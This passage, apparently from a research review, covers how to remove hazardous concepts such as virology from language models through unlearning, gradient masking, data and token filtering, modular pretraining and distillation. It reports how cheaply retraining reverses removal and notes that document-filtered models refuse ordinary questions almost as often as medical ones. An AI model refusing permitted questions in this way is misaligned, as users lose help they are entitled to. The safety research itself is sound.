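Related concepts can also share neurons without being statistically dependent. Knowing the capital of California doesn't help predict the capital of Texas, so in principle a model could lose one fact and keep the other perfectly. The model uses the same neurons for both because the same step, going from a state to its capital, works for every state. A model that learned each capital separately would need more capacity and might do worse on questions it had not seen before. Some of the sharing that makes removal difficult therefore probably also helps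 make the model useful.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment on removal would use pairs of concepts that vary in how closely related their meanings are and in how many neurons they share. A researcher would remove one concept from each pair, equally thoroughly, and measure the damage to the other. If networks pack concepts arbitrarily, many unrelated pairs should share a large number of neurons, and removing one concept should damage the other in those pairs too. If Cammarata is right, such pairs should be rare. Damage to related pairs that share few neurons would suggest another cause, such as overlaps in the residual stream or an imprecise removal method. The entity experiment by Li, Zhu and colleagues did not separate the effect of related meaning from that of shared neurons in this way.

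Another test would use language models to repeat Cammarata's comparison of network sizes. Smaller models should have more neurons that serve unrelated concepts if superposition is right, or neurons that cover broader but still coherent concepts if his account is right. Raters would have to agree in advance on what counts as a single coherent concept and how weak an activation to include. Otherwise, two groups could study the same Colorado neuron and each count it as evidence for its own view.

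Researchers could also report the effect of deleting weak activations separately for each subject, especially rare ones. If the loss rose far more on virology than on ordinary prose, the weak activations would contain knowledge that the 2.9% average doesn't reflect.

The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the Goodfire results would hold for gibberish, for patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and for malicious prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. A neuron that seems to represent a single concept on ordinary text might behave differently on these. Malicious prompts are particularly relevant to removal, because an attacker trying to recover the deleted knowledge would use them.

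## Training a model so that the concept can be taken out

A method that removes a concept after training has to deal with whatever overlaps between concepts the model has learned. A developer who has not yet trained the model can instead confine the target concept to weights that are easy to delete, or keep it out of the training data. Models trained in either way also allow the most direct test of whether entanglement causes collateral damage.

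### Confining biology to reserved weights

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, restricts which weights an example may change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. To confine biology to a small part of a language model, they do the following:

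1. They reserve part of every layer for biology. In a model with 254 million parameters, this is 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words.
2. When the model trains on a biology article, it uses all its weights to predict the text, but the training algorithm updates only the reserved ones.
3. On a random tenth of the other articles, the algorithm sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model has to learn to work without them.
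4. On the remaining articles, training proceeds as usual and can change every weight.

Shilov and colleagues then remove the biology knowledge by setting the reserved weights to zero. Wybitul and colleagues kept those weights for their controlled test in September 2026 and applied ordinary unlearning methods instead.

Their six models were this size and learned from 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, of which 3.7% came from biology articles. Masking covered the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps, depending on the model. On all three measures of distance, the separation between activations for biology and for other text increased with more masking, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. The separation between two groups of non-biology subjects, which served as a control, grew only a quarter to a third as much.

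The researchers then tried to remove biology from each model with RMU and two other methods. Weighted gradient ascent trains normally on the retain set and performs gradient ascent on the forget set, with the most weight on tokens the model predicts most confidently. Weight-divergence regularisation trains on the retain set with a loss that falls as the weights move away from their original values. It never uses the forget set, and the model loses its knowledge of biology because the weights change without any training to preserve that knowledge.

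These comparisons are at equal forgetting, meaning a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. Weighted gradient ascent and RMU did about four times as much damage to the ordinary model as to the most separated models. Weight-divergence regularisation did only 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. It disturbs weights regardless of what they store, which may be why it gained so little from having the biology in one place. RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage as weight-divergence regularisation to begin with, so its fourfold improvement is small in absolute terms.

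The evidence is weaker for the neighbouring subjects: medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. None of the methods trained on these subjects, so nothing protected them. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the ordinary model as in the separated ones. With weight-divergence regularisation, the models were in the expected order, but the margins of error overlapped. With RMU, there was no clear order.

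No other experiment isolates the effect of the model as well as this one, but it covers only one subject and one small model size. Selective gradient masking also concentrates biology in a few weights, so the separated models may be easier to edit partly because the biology is easier to find, and not only because it shares less with other subjects. The six models also had different losses on biology before unlearning, so the same rise of 0.4 may not mean the same amount of forgetting in each.

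### Facts learned in the same passage

The wording of the training text can also make concepts harder to separate. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three language models on 862 facts about 100 invented people and then tried to remove 100 of the facts. One version of the training text combined all the facts about a person, such as Richard Perry's birthplace, job, wife and children, in a short biography. Another version gave each fact its own sentence.

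The researchers varied the strength of unlearning and scored how selective it was. A score of 0.5 means retained facts disappear as fast as the targeted facts, and a perfectly selective method would score 1. When they used newly written sentences as the forget set, the scores were 0.45 to 0.56 after training on biographies and 0.57 to 0.69 after training on separate sentences.

Both cases used the same facts, forget sets and algorithms, so dependence between the facts cannot explain the difference. It probably arises because a model stores facts together when it learns them together. However, the separate sentences also resemble the forget set more closely than the biographies do, and unlearning tends to do less damage anyway when the forget set matches what the model learned.

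Selectivity also improved when the researchers removed everything about 12 people, so that no biography contained both targets and retained facts. It improved again when the models had learned each fact from several paraphrases, which worked at least as well as a single description in 44 of 48 comparisons. A developer who expects requests to remove people's family details could therefore put those details in separate sentences before training, though such requests are hard to predict. Wu and colleagues tested only facts added by fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training.

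### Leaving out documents

The most direct way to produce a model without a concept is to remove text about it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text about hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter passed these documents to a classifier in the final stage, and removed only 5.0% of that stage.

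Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. When the researchers asked WMDP's biology questions without showing the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no measurable loss on subjects outside biology. The removal also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much retraining as safeguards added after training withstood.

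That much retraining still costs only about $50 for someone who already has suitable text, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). *Deep Ignorance* suggests that collecting the text is the bigger obstacle, since creating the WMDP benchmark cost over $200,000. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included the passage containing the answer.

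Filters can also remove much less than this. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model kept its useful abilities, but its accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by only 33% relative to chance, so most of its advantage over guessing remained.

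Document filters are also imprecise. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are actually hazardous. The other 56% could have taught the model something useful.

### Leaving out single words

A developer can keep a document in the training data but avoid training the model on its dangerous words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method to try to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They found about 600 medical features in a sparse autoencoder and used them to label tokens in a sample of text. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training set. The classifier reads the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may be a medical term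 in one sentence and a computing term in another. During training, the algorithm ignores the model's errors on medical tokens and, in one version, also replaces those tokens with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at many filter settings. At equal loss on medical text, token filtering consistently damaged the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. Some of the damage from document filtering was therefore avoidable, because it came from discarding useful text along with the medical text.

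In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing the medical tokens raised the medical loss to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering raised it to that of one trained with about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and no worse on other subjects.

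A model kept ignorant of a subject may fail to recognise dangerous questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, and no knowledge test would detect this collateral damage.

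### Filtering viruses from protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, tested filtering on models of proteins. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

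The filter affected viral proteins far more than others. Loss on proteins from other organisms changed by at most 0.008 nats, while loss on viral proteins differed by 0.36 to 0.44 nats at 650 million parameters. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 for viral proteins and stayed about the same for the rest. However, the loss figure for other organisms is an average over 3,000 proteins, so it could hide worse performance on the few that closely resemble viral ones.

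The model mostly lost ability on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018, so the filter hardly changed how well the model predicts the effects of flu mutations.

Filtering was not durable either, because retraining on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. Retraining the largest model cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so filtering may protect larger models better, but the cost would have to rise a great deal to stop a determined attacker.

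### Deleting the reserved weights

Filtering depends on how well the articles are labeled, and articles on medicine or farming also contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given loss on general subjects, deleting the reserved weights left the model worse at biology than either filter did.

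The advantage comes from how training handles unlabelled text about biology. Once the labelled articles have trained the reserved weights on biology, an unlabelled passage about biology mostly changes those same weights, so deleting them also removes what the model learned from that passage. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect, called absorption, in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the concept to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish.

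The removal reduced general ability only slightly. The Wikipedia model's loss on general subjects matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. The removal was also as hard to reverse as strict filtering. Bringing the loss on biology back to the ordinary model's level took 92 million tokens of biology text after either method, compared with 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU.

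These models are too small to answer WMDP's questions, so the evidence covers only how well they predict text. Biology is also more common in Wikipedia than hazardous knowledge would be in a normal training set, and absorption might be weaker for a rarer concept.

### Modules for different users

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several concepts at once. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules to every layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on virology text always updates the virology module, but in the main experiment it updates the shared weights only half the time. Updating the shared weights more often would make the model better at virology but virology harder to remove.

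After training, the operator can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 versions of one model. A biology tutor for the public could run without the virology module, while a vaccine laboratory could have it switched on. The public tutor would still lose its introductory virology, but anyone with a legitimate need could use a version that includes the module.

Roland and colleagues express each result as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep and 0.94 on the shared material, compared with 0.96 for both with filtering. The ratio was much lower on the removed topics. For stories about deadlines, for example, it was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. A model can predict much of such a story from its general knowledge of English, so a ratio well above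 zero doesn't mean the removal failed.

GRAM also closely matched filtering on the four technical subjects in a model with 800 million parameters. Producing five versions of the model took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM, whose modules added at most 10% to the active weights in the MLP layers. When half the training data had no labels, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, presumably because of absorption.

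The researchers tested GRAM on models with up to five billion parameters, and removal became more effective as the models grew. But a module can isolate only what the rest of the model doesn't need, and the researchers warn that if a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

### Suppressing the concept throughout training

A model trained on filtered data can still infer some of the missing subject from the text that remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) counter this by also training against the target subject. They removed the most medical 20% of their training data and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

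The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much the loss on correct answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring the loss on such papers back to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million |
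| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million |

DETER suppressed medicine more than token filtering did and damaged biology less. Compared with RMU, it did about half the damage to biology but suppressed medicine slightly less, and it was much harder to undo. These advantages depend on model size, since in the smallest models DETER damaged biology slightly more than RMU did. Glarou and Jaggi also trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Two million tokens is only 0.01% of the text the model had been trained on.

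Training algorithms keep running averages of recent updates, and DETER keeps separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi let the two share their averages in a small model, loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. Loss on medical papers also rose far more, but nearly all of the extra rise disappeared within a few steps of retraining, and the removal was no harder to undo. Since the model design, data and objective were the same, the extra damage to biology came entirely from less precise removal. Loss on general text barely changed.

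### Copying the behaviour into a new network

A developer with a finished model can still get some of the benefit of retraining from scratch through distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing model (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used distillation to test whether a model that behaves as if it never learned something still stores that knowledge.

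Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained two students to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both copied the teacher almost perfectly, so testing their answers could not distinguish them. But when the researchers retrained them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual weights improved quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the English-only model. Removing multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic gave the same pattern.

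This suggests a practical recipe: unlearn the target, then distil the result into a fresh network. Lee and colleagues found that the student copied the useful behaviour and left most of the hidden knowledge behind. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise.

Here α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the scale of the noise. The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one. With a large α, removal was as hard to reverse with UNDO as with training on perfectly filtered data, and UNDO used 60% to 80% as much computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

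Distillation makes removal harder to reverse but not more precise, because the student learns from a teacher that unlearning has already damaged. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for a method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain about the forget set. RMU also removed less of the target, and its student was easier to retrain on what had been removed. The developer therefore still needs a selective unlearning method for the first step.

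A member of the team drew a stronger conclusion in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The writer argues that networks do not store abilities as separate parts, so removing one for good means rebuilding the structure that supports many others, and the compute this takes depends on how much has to change. The writer concludes that the search for lasting removal that takes little compute "may be misguided", and that developers should design models for removal from the start.

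The experiment supports only part of this. It shows that training a model on the right outputs can leave the knowledge in its weights. It does not test methods that choose which weights to edit, such as PISCES, or which directions to leave alone, such as CIR. Wybitul and colleagues also show that how much removing a concept damages useful output depends on how the model stores it. The essay's practical advice follows from either view, but a developer who takes it has to know before training which concepts may need to be removed.

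### The filtered model as a yardstick

A model trained without the target offers a way to measure avoidable damage. Suppose the biology tutor's developer trains a twin of the tutor on the same data with dangerous virology left out. Let O be the ordinary tutor's score on introductory virology, F the twin's score, and U the tutor's score after unlearning. Then

O − U = (O − F) + (F − U).

The argument is that O − F measures how much introductory virology depends on dangerous virology, because the twin was never trained on the dangerous material and so has no entanglement with it. The further loss, F − U, must then come from entanglement in the tutor or from an imprecise method. If O, F and U were 60%, 50% and 30%, the developer would attribute 10 points of the loss to the subject matter and 20 to the tutor and the method.

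Leaving viral proteins out of the protein models' training data made almost no difference to their average loss on other proteins. If a developer later unlearned viral proteins and that loss rose noticeably, the missing knowledge of viral proteins would not be a good explanation. Wybitul and colleagues use a similar comparison to decide when to stop unlearning. They stop soon after the model's loss on biology exceeds that of one trained without biology articles, because any further rise reflects general damage.

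But O − F can overstate how much useful ability depends on the target. A filter removes harmless text along with the target, and Rathi and Radford's comparison shows that this alone can damage a neighbouring subject. Text about the target may also teach things that remain useful without it. For instance, a medical article about antibiotics teaches some chemistry. A model trained on the article might keep that chemistry after the medicine is removed, but the twin was never trained on the article and so couldn't learn the chemistry from it.

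A model can have a concept removed and still do better on related subjects than a model trained on strictly filtered data. After Shilov and colleagues deleted the weights reserved for biology, their model had a lower loss on medicine, chemistry and environment than the strictly filtered model, even though it was worse at biology. Some of the damage that strict filtering did to those subjects was therefore not a necessary result of knowing less biology.

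O − F can also be too small. This happens if the filter misses some of the target, because the twin then learns things it should not know. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that dual-use signals may remain in the representations of filtered biology models, where a linear classifier can find them. Filtering also leaves room for more training on everything else. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, document filtering slightly improved the loss on general text, and a gain like that could hide a real dependence. Training the twin on the same amount of retained text as the original would avoid this problem.

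In the billion-parameter models, the choice of filter greatly changes how much of the damage counts as avoidable. RMU left the loss on biology questions 1.13 higher than in the unfiltered model. Of that increase, 0.44 is due to dependence and 0.69 is avoidable if the document-filtered model is the twin, but 1.01 is due to dependence and 0.12 is avoidable if the token-filtered model is. Neither split is reliable. The document-filtered model still knew much more medicine than the RMU model appeared to, so the two are not at equal removal. DETER suppressed medicine more than token filtering did but raised the biology loss by only 0.59, so a model can apparently lose that much medicine without its biology loss rising by 1.01.

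A weaker version of the argument still holds. Suppose a filtered model knows no more about the target than an unlearned one, even after retraining, and does better on a useful subject. Then the unlearned model's extra loss on that subject was avoidable, because the filtered model lacks the target without having that loss. This is true even if the filter also removed harmless text, since that only makes the filtered model worse. But if the filtered model has the same loss, that loss may be necessary, or a better filter might have prevented it.

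Even the weaker argument shows only that a developer willing to train again could have reached the twin's score. It does not show that any method could have done so starting from the finished tutor, where the concept is already entangled with useful abilities.

Measuring damage in a large model with a second training run is also very expensive. Using smaller models would be cheaper, if the results carried over to large ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, document filtering raised the loss on biology questions by 0.49, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.44 in models of about 110 million, 220 million, 520 million and one billion parameters. The lack of a clear trend with size is encouraging, but the largest of these models is far smaller than the ones developers would want to measure.
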